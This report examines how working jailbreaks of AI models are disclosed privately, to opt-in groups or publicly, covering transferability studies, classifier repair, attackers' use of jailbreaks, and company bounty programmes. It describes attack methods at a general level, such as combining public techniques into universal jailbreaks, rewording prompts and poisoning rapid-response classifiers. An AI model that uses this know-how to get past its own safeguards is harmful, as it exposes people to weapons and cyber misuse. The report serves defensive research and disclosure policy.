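# Sharing working jailbreaks between AI organisations: private, opt-in and public disclosure

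## What a jailbreak is, and what it means to disclose one

Companies that release general-purpose AI models try to stop them from giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those protections and obtains output the company meant to block. Academic researchers, hobbyists, paid testers and criminals all find jailbreaks. Disclosing a jailbreak means telling others about it, and a well-meaning finder has to decide whom to tell. The model's developer can use the information to fix the model, and rival developers may need it too, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. But people who want to misuse the models can also use it. Most of the argument about disclosure is about who should be told what, and how soon.

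### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Safeguards are all the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists safety training, controls on who gets access, monitoring after the fact, and safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks prompts or answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

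A theatre might run a chatbot for visitors and want it never to name the murderer in the current whodunnit. The theatre trains the chatbot to decline the question and uses a small classifier to check every answer for the name. If a visitor finds an odd wording that gets the chatbot to give the name without the classifier catching it, that wording is a jailbreak. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for this question, and universal if the same trick also brings out the staff discount codes, the plot of next season's play and anything else the theatre wanted to withhold. It is transferable if it also works on a chatbot built by a different company. The visitor would also have some attack data, which is the material a jailbreak leaves behind: the prompt, the method, the transcript, the forbidden output and a tally of how often the trick worked.

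Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ slightly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, to include a technique that unlocks one whole class of harmful behaviour. Breadth matters because serious misuse seldom depends on a single answer. When Anthropic set its protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it assumed that an attacker would need dozens of queries spread over weeks or months. On that assumption, a jailbreak that worked for only one query would not be enough.

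A jailbreak's breadth doesn't determine whether it transfers to other models, since a narrow jailbreak may work on five companies' models and a universal one on only a single model. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, use "transferable" for AI flaws of every kind, and observe that researchers who do report a flaw sometimes tell only one of the developers it affects.

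### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Most of the vocabulary of disclosure comes from software security, but jailbreaks are only partly comparable to software vulnerabilities. A software vulnerability is usually a mistake in the code, and correcting the mistake removes the vulnerability. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a problem in an AI model may require retraining, a different architecture or even a new definition of what the model is for. Models also behave probabilistically, so the same prompt can fail four times and succeed on the fifth, and there is no clear boundary between exploited and unexploited models. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports to state how often the bad output appears. Outsiders usually cannot see which version of a model they are using, and they cannot reproduce the problem after a repair. A finder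 who kept poor records may have no way to show that the jailbreak ever worked.

Developers seldom fix a jailbreak permanently. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples roughly where the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests lies, and that better examples sharpen this boundary but never make it exact. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant, and adds that software flaws are in general easier to find and patch. When Anthropic fixed one reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the new classifier blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but not in all of them.

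Developers can still make jailbreaks rare and hard to find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that testers attacked for 1,700 hours, in 198,000 attempts, without finding a universal jailbreak. A few months later, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models and their defences differed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

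A repair usually inconveniences innocent users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. The classifier that closed the Fable 5 jailbreak flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's first system of this type raised the share of harmless queries refused by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. Further work can reduce the inconvenience. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* likewise describes an Anthropic update that triggers on many fewer harmless biology questions than the version at launch. One benefit of early warning is that it gives a developer time to make the repair more precise.

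How widely a repair applies depends on where the model runs. Most commercial models run on computers that the developer controls, so a new classifier protects every copy at once. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from CERT/CC, the oldest coordinator of software-flaw reports, notes that online services in general have this advantage, while repairs take longer to reach programs that customers must update themselves. Open-weight models are much harder to repair because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A developer can release a better-protected version later but cannot recall the old copies, which can be run without a classifier or monitoring, so a jailbreak for an old copy works for as long as somebody keeps the file.

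This difference weakens one old argument for publishing. CERT/CC observes that news of a software flaw often prompts people to install the patch, and that fewer people install a fix that the vendor releases silently. Users of a hosted AI model have nothing to install, so anyone who wants a jailbreak of such a model made public needs another reason, such as putting pressure on the developer or letting other researchers learn from it.

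Sometimes it is unclear who should receive the report. CERT/CC published a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, and could not say whom to notify. The inventors of the method had not deployed the faulty systems, and nobody had a list of the people who had. A transferable jailbreak is easier to report because the large developers are well known, but Longpre and Appel note that many companies build products on those developers' models without saying so publicly.

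### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw privately told only the vendor, the company behind the product. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, ran through the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, this directly led to the founding of a response team on 14 November of that year, which became the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. At first, according to Schneier (2001) in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, CERT/CC took in reports, verified them, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix existed. Because it didn't publish until there was a fix, vendors had little reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws stayed open for years.

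The full disclosure movement grew out of that frustration. Researchers began to post flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and vendors rushed to patch them. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman describe the practice as one way hackers of the 1990s gained acceptance as security professionals. People never quite agreed on how much full disclosure had to reveal. A 1999 article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, said that the point was to inform defenders, not to publish exploits, meaning working attack code. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, however, says that full disclosure typically includes such code.

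Microsoft was the loudest critic of publishing the details of software flaws. Scott Culp, who managed the company's security response, complained in 2001 of "information anarchy" and pointed to worms such as Code Red and Nimda, which attackers wrote after researchers had shown how the underlying flaws worked. Schneier answered that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before its vendor did, and that vendors dismissed flaws as theoretical until someone demonstrated them. But he also wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, condemned the distribution of easy-to-use attack tools, and opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody can easily fix and whose exploitation would do serious harm. A dangerous universal jailbreak fits that last exception well.

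CERT/CC had by then changed its own rule. CERT/CC (2000) announced that, from 9 October 2000, it would publish reported vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It warns vendors before publishing, credits the finder, and issues an advisory called a Vulnerability Note, in which vendors can state any disagreement.

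This compromise is called coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publication comes later. The agreed period of confidentiality in between is called the embargo. Older texts use the term "responsible disclosure", which CERT/CC rejects in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* as vague and too likely to turn a practical problem into an argument about good and bad conduct. Deadlines differ, but *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) treats 90 days as the industry norm. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, with 30 more if a patch is out but few people have installed it.

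AI tools have recently made embargoes harder to maintain. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another of his cases, a researcher had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quoted a colleague who was tempted to give up embargoes for anything found with a language model's help, and listed other maintainers who seemed to agree. An embargo protects people only while the finding is hard to repeat, so it may help with a jailbreak that took specialists months to find, but will not help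 with one that a hobbyist can put together from known tricks.

CERT/CC has already covered jailbreaks in its usual format, publishing a Vulnerability Note titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* in April 2025.

### The four choices in any disclosure

Anyone who passes on a jailbreak has to decide what to share, with whom, when, and on what conditions. What to share is the least obvious, because a finding has parts that can be shared separately, and some are much more dangerous than others.

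| What the finder shares | In the theatre example | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a jailbreak exists | Somebody got the chatbot to name the murderer | Start looking, knowing there is something to find |
| Its general type | An odd wording did it | Look in the right place |
| The method | How to compose such a wording | Rebuild it with some skill, and adapt it to other questions |
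| The exact prompt | The wording itself | Paste it in and read the name |
| The outputs | The murderer's name | Skip the chatbot altogether |

The bottom row has no close parallel in software. Attack code loses most of its value once everyone has installed the patch, but usable weapon instructions stay dangerous even after the model that wrote them is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want full prompts and harmful outputs kept confidential, and would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The public material for *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in language-model systems, consists of sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Full transcripts go only to the affected companies and, in confidence, to the paper's reviewers.

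CERT/CC points out that disclosure is meant to prompt action, so it fails if the discloser withholds details the recipient needs in order to act. A developer who hears only that a jailbreak exists can do very little about it.

A finder can disclose a jailbreak to one developer, to a wider group that may include rival developers, government bodies and vetted researchers, or to everybody. CERT/CC shares unpublished reports fairly widely with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose own products are unaffected. The finder can publish at once, wait for a fix, wait a fixed number of days, or never publish. Waiting for a fix caused problems in CERT/CC's early years. With jailbreaks, the developer and finder may also disagree about whether a partial repair counts as a fix.

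Conditions are the promises attached to a disclosure. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a researcher to reveal what they found. Unlike an embargo, it need not have an end date. It may come with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A company can also promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith, which is called a safe harbour. The parties also have to agree whether a recipient may pass the material on. For drafts, CERT/CC suggests the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely a document may be shared.

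### Private, opt-in and public disclosure

Different answers to the four questions give three basic kinds of disclosure. Private disclosure means telling only the affected developer, in confidence. Opt-in sharing means passing the jailbreak, on agreed terms, to a group of organisations that have chosen to join. Public disclosure means releasing the jailbreak, or a description of it, to anyone.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets one company's model to help break into computer networks, and the prompt also works on two rivals' models. If she discloses it privately, she sends the first company everything, including the transcripts and the success rate, under an NDA. That company fixes its model. The two rivals aren't told, and the prompt keeps working on their models until somebody else finds it.

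Under opt-in sharing, the prompt goes to a group that all three companies have joined. Under the group's terms, members may use it to test and repair their own models but may not pass it on. All three can now act, within days if they move quickly. A fourth company that never joined and its customers remain exposed without knowing it.

If she posts the prompt on her website, the fourth company can see it at the same time as the others, and so can anyone who wants to break into a network. She could instead wait for the repairs and then describe the jailbreak without printing the prompt. That is also public disclosure, but it gives both defenders and attackers less information.

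The labels are not standard. CERT/CC uses "private disclosure" for a vendor telling only its own customers about a flaw. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* uses "discretionary" instead of "private" for a report made to one organisation, because that organisation then decides whether to tell the public. The disclosure models can also be combined. Coordinated disclosure begins as private disclosure and ends as public disclosure, and it can include a closed group in between if several developers share the flaw. A finder can manage this process alone or hand it to a clearinghouse, an independent body that receives reports, grades them and passes them to every affected party, much as CERT/CC has done for software.

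## What defenders and attackers gain from a shared jailbreak

Sharing a jailbreak with more developers helps only if the jailbreak works on their models and they can use it to fix them. The harm from sharing it depends on what attackers could already do. Researchers have measured some of these factors, mostly in laboratory tests and often on models that companies have since replaced. They have not counted the attacks that any particular disclosure prevented or caused.

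### How often a jailbreak transfers

In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on one open-weight model succeeded without further adjustment 21% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At rates like these, someone who has jailbroken one model cannot tell whether the same prompt works on rival models without trying it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies.

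Similarity between models may partly explain why a jailbreak that works on one also works on another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 20 open-weight models in 380 pairings, measuring how similar each pair's internal representations are. These are the numerical patterns a model forms when it processes text. The more similar two models were, the more vulnerable they were to the same jailbreaks, and strong jailbreaks transferred between all the highly similar pairs. They also transferred between some dissimilar pairs, so a developer cannot assume that an unusual model is safe. Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's representations, so this result is of limited use in deciding whom to warn. It does suggest warning companies that have adapted an affected open-weight model, since a lightly modified copy probably resembles the original.

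Early publication is also riskier when a jailbreak transfers to other developers' models, as Longpre and Appel note. The first developer may have fixed its model before the others have started.

### Repairing a model from a few examples

A developer may need only one working prompt to block most jailbreaks of the same kind. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six known kinds of jailbreak on three language models, each with a classifier that checked incoming prompts. They gave the defence one successful attack of each kind. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per kind, applying the same trick to other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the classifier had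 never seen. Without the imitations, about 12% of all these attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

In the theatre example, the developer could take one odd wording that got the chatbot to name the murderer and generate a thousand similar prompts asking for the discount codes or next season's plot. Trained on these, the classifier would learn to recognise the trick whatever the visitor was after. Most of the defensive value therefore lies in the first working prompt, and five hundred near-copies add little that the developer could not generate itself.

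Peng and colleagues say that fast repair suits misuse that takes many exchanges over a long period, because the developer has time to notice and respond. If a single answer can cause serious damage, the repair comes too late. Attackers who know how the system learns may also find ways to evade it.

Later tests on other filters had similar results. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an existing filter stopped as few as 12% of attacks of kinds it had not been trained on, while the paper's own filter, designed to detect unfamiliar prompts and learn from them, stopped all such attacks after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a filter in commercial use through repeated retraining. The filter's score on one new category of forbidden content, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, rose from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three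 published jailbreak methods it had never trained on. AdaptiveGuard scored only 18.80 on the territorial category, because those prompts looked ordinary and never triggered its learning. An outside report is especially useful for such attacks, which a developer's own monitoring may miss.

However, shared examples become less useful as jailbreaks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month alone. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained a detector every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, the share it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, while it flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. The dataset is partly a reconstruction, because the team sampled many of the prompts from a public website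 in proportion to users' votes. Weekly retraining worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, and the researchers warn that it fails against completely new techniques. A developer with plenty of traffic can probably keep up with gradual changes on its own, so it gains most from outsiders who share new kinds of jailbreak.

Accepting examples from outsiders is also risky. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies including Anthropic use rapid response in their products, and that an attacker who slips doctored examples into the process can teach the classifier to block harmless prompts or let jailbreaks through. Any group that pools attack data therefore needs to know where each example came from.

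Reporting jailbreaks has also led to fixes in commercial systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes finding attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reporting them, and working with the companies to fix them. The institute has jailbroken every model it has tested, but some now take more time and expertise to jailbreak than their predecessors did.

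### What attackers do with jailbreaks

Jailbreaking once made many models less competent as well as more compliant. Researchers call this loss of competence the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and finds that the tax shrinks as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost no performance on harmless biology questions. An attacker who gets past a strong model's safeguards can therefore expect close to its full ability.

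Some attackers share jailbreaks with one another whether or not researchers publish any. Some of the most detailed evidence of misuse comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, ISIS has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders to get past safeguards. Both Boko Haram factions have set up AI units, and members use chatbots from at least six companies. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* quotes Juelich's call to test safeguards against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back".

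The interviews leave much uncertain. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they were describing much older models, and Juelich wrote that users had circumvented "some safeguards". Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. But GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that malicious users often need no jailbreak, because an ordinary, convincing conversation is enough to get dangerous answers. Where that is true, publishing a jailbreak or keeping it secret makes little difference to the danger.

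### How long public prompts keep working

Many jailbreaks are already public. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 user accounts that posted them shared only one, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. One Reddit forum for such prompts then had about 13,500 members. *Dark LLMs* (2025) puts its membership at about 141,000.

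Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for that whole time. An update to ChatGPT in November 2023 then pushed about 71% of the prompts below a 10% success rate. The repair was shallow, since the researchers raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 86% by changing a tenth of the words.

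More recent evidence suggests that the exact wording of a public prompt stops being useful sooner than the idea behind it. In one test in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four older published attacks failed completely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while a newer attack derived from published research still succeeded more than a third of the time after disclosure and model updates. Someone who publishes the method but withholds the prompt may therefore be disclosing the part that stays useful longer.

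### Hundreds of jailbreaks from public techniques

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that Gleave leads, tested how far an attacker could get with public material alone. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 simple techniques, nearly all from papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team ran 1,000 random combinations, and 500 chosen by one experienced tester, against the flagship models of four companies.

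The team first tested each combination on a small number of harmful requests, then tested those that did well on the full set of 360. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
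|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These counts are also evidence about transfer. Since 385 and 231 add up to 616, at least 116 of the expert's 500 combinations must have worked on both Grok and Gemini. None worked on Claude or GPT. Transfer seems to depend heavily on how well the receiving model is defended.

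The cost figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, and the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. It also left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more but work better against strong defences. A score of zero therefore does not prove that a model is secure. GPT-5.5 scored zero as well, although the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

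Newer models still differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break leading models. They succeeded 2.8% of the time, with rates from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest. A single success in such a contest is a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak.

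For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as FAR.AI tested them, publishing one more jailbreak would have added little to the harm attackers could already do, so keeping it secret would have given people little protection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks by searching for about fifteen minutes.

Publishing a jailbreak can help attackers even against weak models. On Grok, random combinations of techniques worked about 6% of the time, while the expert's choices worked 77% of the time. The expert mostly contributed by knowing which public techniques to combine, and a published list of successful combinations would give everyone that knowledge. Timm and colleagues left such details out of the public version. They sent the full version to the companies before publication and offer it on request to governments,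 developers and established security researchers.

Fixing one jailbreak at a time is also nearly useless when hundreds remain. The developer has to block whole classes, and FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a class with a known defence. SpaceXAI has blocked whole classes in biology, where the expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. The counts in the other four areas stayed about level or rose.

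Secrecy until the repair was much more valuable for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because universal jailbreaks for these models were scarce and publishing one would have given attackers something they could not easily assemble themselves. The finding does not support hiding a jailbreak from the developers of any of the four models. Attackers can recombine public techniques whether or not the developer is told, but a developer that isn't told lacks the example it needs.

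### A worked example

Suppose that one jailbreak works on the models of four developers. The numbers here are invented. Each unfixed model is misused once a day while few people know the jailbreak, and 20 times a day once it is public. A developer fixes its model in 10 days if it knows about the jailbreak, and in 90 days if nobody tells it. For simplicity, every case of misuse counts as equally harmful, although jailbreaks differ greatly in severity.

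If the finder tells one developer, that developer's model has 10 cases and the other three have 90 each, for a total of 280. If the finder tells nobody, the total is 360.

If she tells all four, more people know about the jailbreak and it may leak. With a 5% chance of an immediate leak, the expected rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 cases a day for each model, or 4 × 10 × 1.95 = 78 cases across four models exposed for 10 days. Publishing at once also alerts all four, but leads to 4 × 10 × 20 = 800 cases.

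Suppose one of the four developers ignores private reports for 90 days. This is realistic, since Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If the finder tells all four developers and never publishes, the three responsive ones account for 3 × 10 × 1.95 = 58.5 cases and the unresponsive one for 90 × 1.95 = 175.5, for a total of 234.

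She could instead publish after a 30-day embargo, which makes the unresponsive developer fix its model on day 35. That model has 30 × 1.95 = 58.5 cases during the embargo and 5 × 20 = 100 afterwards. Including the other three models, the total is 217 cases.

| What the finder does | Cases if all four developers act on reports | Cases if one ignores private reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tells one developer | 280 | 280, or 360 if she picks the one that ignores her |
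| Tells all four, never publishes | 78 | 234 |
| Tells all four, publishes after 30 days | 78 | 217 |
| Publishes at once | 800 | 800 |

The embargo costs nothing when everybody repairs on time, because by day 30 no model is still exposed.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

Telling all four developers gives fewer cases than telling one, unless the chance of an immediate leak is above about 32%. This assumes that a developer told alone never leaks. Telling one developer is also better if the jailbreak works only on that developer's model. It then gives 10 cases, against 19.5 for telling all four, because the other three could leak the jailbreak and have nothing to repair. If the jailbreak works on two models, telling all four is already better, with 39 cases against 100 for telling one.

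The example also assumes that publication multiplies misuse by 20. If attackers have good substitutes, as they did for the weaker models in FAR.AI's test, the multiplier could be much smaller. With a multiplier of six, immediate publication leads to 240 cases of misuse, which is fewer than telling a single developer but still more than the 50 from telling all four in confidence, as long as all four respond. Good substitutes would also mean that repairing this one jailbreak prevents less misuse than the example assumes, so the differences between all the choices would shrink.

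With an unresponsive developer, the embargo only narrowly beats permanent secrecy. If the developer takes six days to act after publication instead of five, the total rises from 217 cases to 237, and permanent secrecy becomes the better option. The ranking also changes if publication raises misuse to 30 cases a day instead of 20. But the threat of publication may prompt the developer to act sooner. If it finishes its repair by day 30 to avoid embarrassment, the total is only 117 cases.

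Two further changes make it worse to tell only one developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. If all the misuse moves to whichever models remain unfixed, telling one developer gives 360 cases, as many as telling nobody, while telling all four still gives 78. Or suppose that a stranger finds the same jailbreak and posts it on day 30. The three uninformed developers each suffer 30 days of misuse before the post and 10 after it while they finish their repairs, which brings the total for telling one developer to 700 cases. If the finder had told all four, they would have finished long before the post.

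The ranking changes most when one of the models can never be fixed. If one of the four is an open-weight model whose old copies stay in use, publishing after 30 days leads to about 6,817 cases over a year, because the public rate continues for the remaining 335 days and publicity doesn't lead to a fix. Telling all four developers and never publishing leads to about 770. Telling only one of the three developers that can fix their models leads to 555, because even a 5% chance of a leak adds many cases when the exposure lasts all year. Wide sharing leads to the fewest cases again only if the group can keep the chance of a leak to about 2% or less.

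## Reporting in confidence to one developer

A private report protects users of rival models with the same weakness only if somebody passes it on. The developer's terms determine whether the finder may do so, or discuss the jailbreak at all, and they differ between companies and sometimes within one. Anthropic, for example, pays well for biology jailbreaks but forbids finders to discuss them, while it pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks and lets finders publish them.

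### From application to payment at Anthropic

Anthropic pays bounties only for universal jailbreaks that get a model to give detailed information about biological threats. Under the terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, testers apply through an online form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Those it accepts get an invitation through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, and sign an NDA.

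Anthropic then gives her free access to its most advanced model, with the classifiers currently protecting it, on condition that she uses it only for authorised testing. It also gives her a set of harmful biology questions and asks her to find a technique that gets the model to answer them.

A researcher can submit a report at any time. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the answers she obtained are. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale, so vague answers presumably earn less than precise ones. Anthropic alone decides whether the answers reveal enough to qualify.

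Suppose Anthropic pays her and repairs the model a week later. She may tell people that the programme exists and that she took part. She may not describe the jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even though it no longer works. She also may not reveal the questions, the names of other participants, or anything about the classifiers and models she tested. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever she submitted, indefinitely and with no further obligation to her. So if her technique also works on a rival's model, Anthropic may warn the rival, but she probably has to ask Anthropic first.

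The programme has grown since August 2024, when Anthropic offered up to $15,000 and covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next round ran until 18 May 2025 and paid up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of classifiers that the company had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). The present programme has no end date. Anthropic lists the bounty among the measures that make up ASL-3, its stricter tier of protection, so its safeguards rely partly on outsiders' reports.

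Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who fails to get into a bounty programme, or refuses the NDA, has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about such weapons. This claim is too strong for Anthropic. The company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for anyone who has identified a universal jailbreak that elicits information on biological threats. Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email, although its two security policies give different addresses. An outsider who reports a jailbreak has fewer assurances than someone who reports an ordinary security flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but excludes adversarial testing of models.

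### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's programme began as a series of contests. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt. The first team to do so with several prompts would get $10,000. A contest for GPT-5 followed in September. The next, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), set five questions and required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation system.

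OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Those terms were still in place in late October. Researchers apply with a short account of their experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. In the contests, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

OpenAI's pass mark is easier to understand than Anthropic's because a prompt passes only if it gets all five questions answered. But OpenAI's contests promised the full prize only to the first winner. Someone who found a second, unrelated universal jailbreak had no guaranteed reward for reporting it, even though OpenAI would have needed to fix that one too. Anthropic avoids this problem by offering a payment for each new jailbreak.

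Outside biology, OpenAI offers much less. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) whose scope includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or document to hijack another person's AI agent. The hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its occasional private campaigns. It may still reward an unlisted flaw if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

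The biology reward is large by the standards of the field. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that critical flaws in OpenAI's software normally earn a base payment of up to $30,000, while exceptional ones can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. *Program Scope*, from 0DIN, an independent bounty that covers many companies' models, lists $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails, though this is presumably far easier than defeating OpenAI's biology challenge.

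### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google explicitly excluded them when it launched a bounty for AI products in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The bounty pays up to $30,000 for a security flaw, including bonuses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google wants people to report jailbreaks with the feedback tools inside its products.

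Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One is a thumbs-down button, with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Google sends no acknowledgement, and the user cannot find out whether anyone acted on the complaint. Another is a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe the method that produced it. Developers need to know the method to block related attacks.

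Google's stated reason is that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. OpenAI once took a similar view, writing in the rules for its security bounty that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asking people to report them on a separate form. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough, at least for the kinds of attack tested.

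Google's argument is stronger as a reason not to pay for every jailbreak. FAR.AI's tester found 231 combinations of public techniques that worked as universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At Anthropic's top rate of $35,000 each, paying for all of them would cost about $8.1 million. Google could reject many as duplicates or as irrelevant to biology, but it would still have to sort through them. Large bounties may therefore be practical only for models that are already hard to jailbreak. The argument doesn't explain why Google has no unpaid channel where a researcher can describe a method and get a reply.

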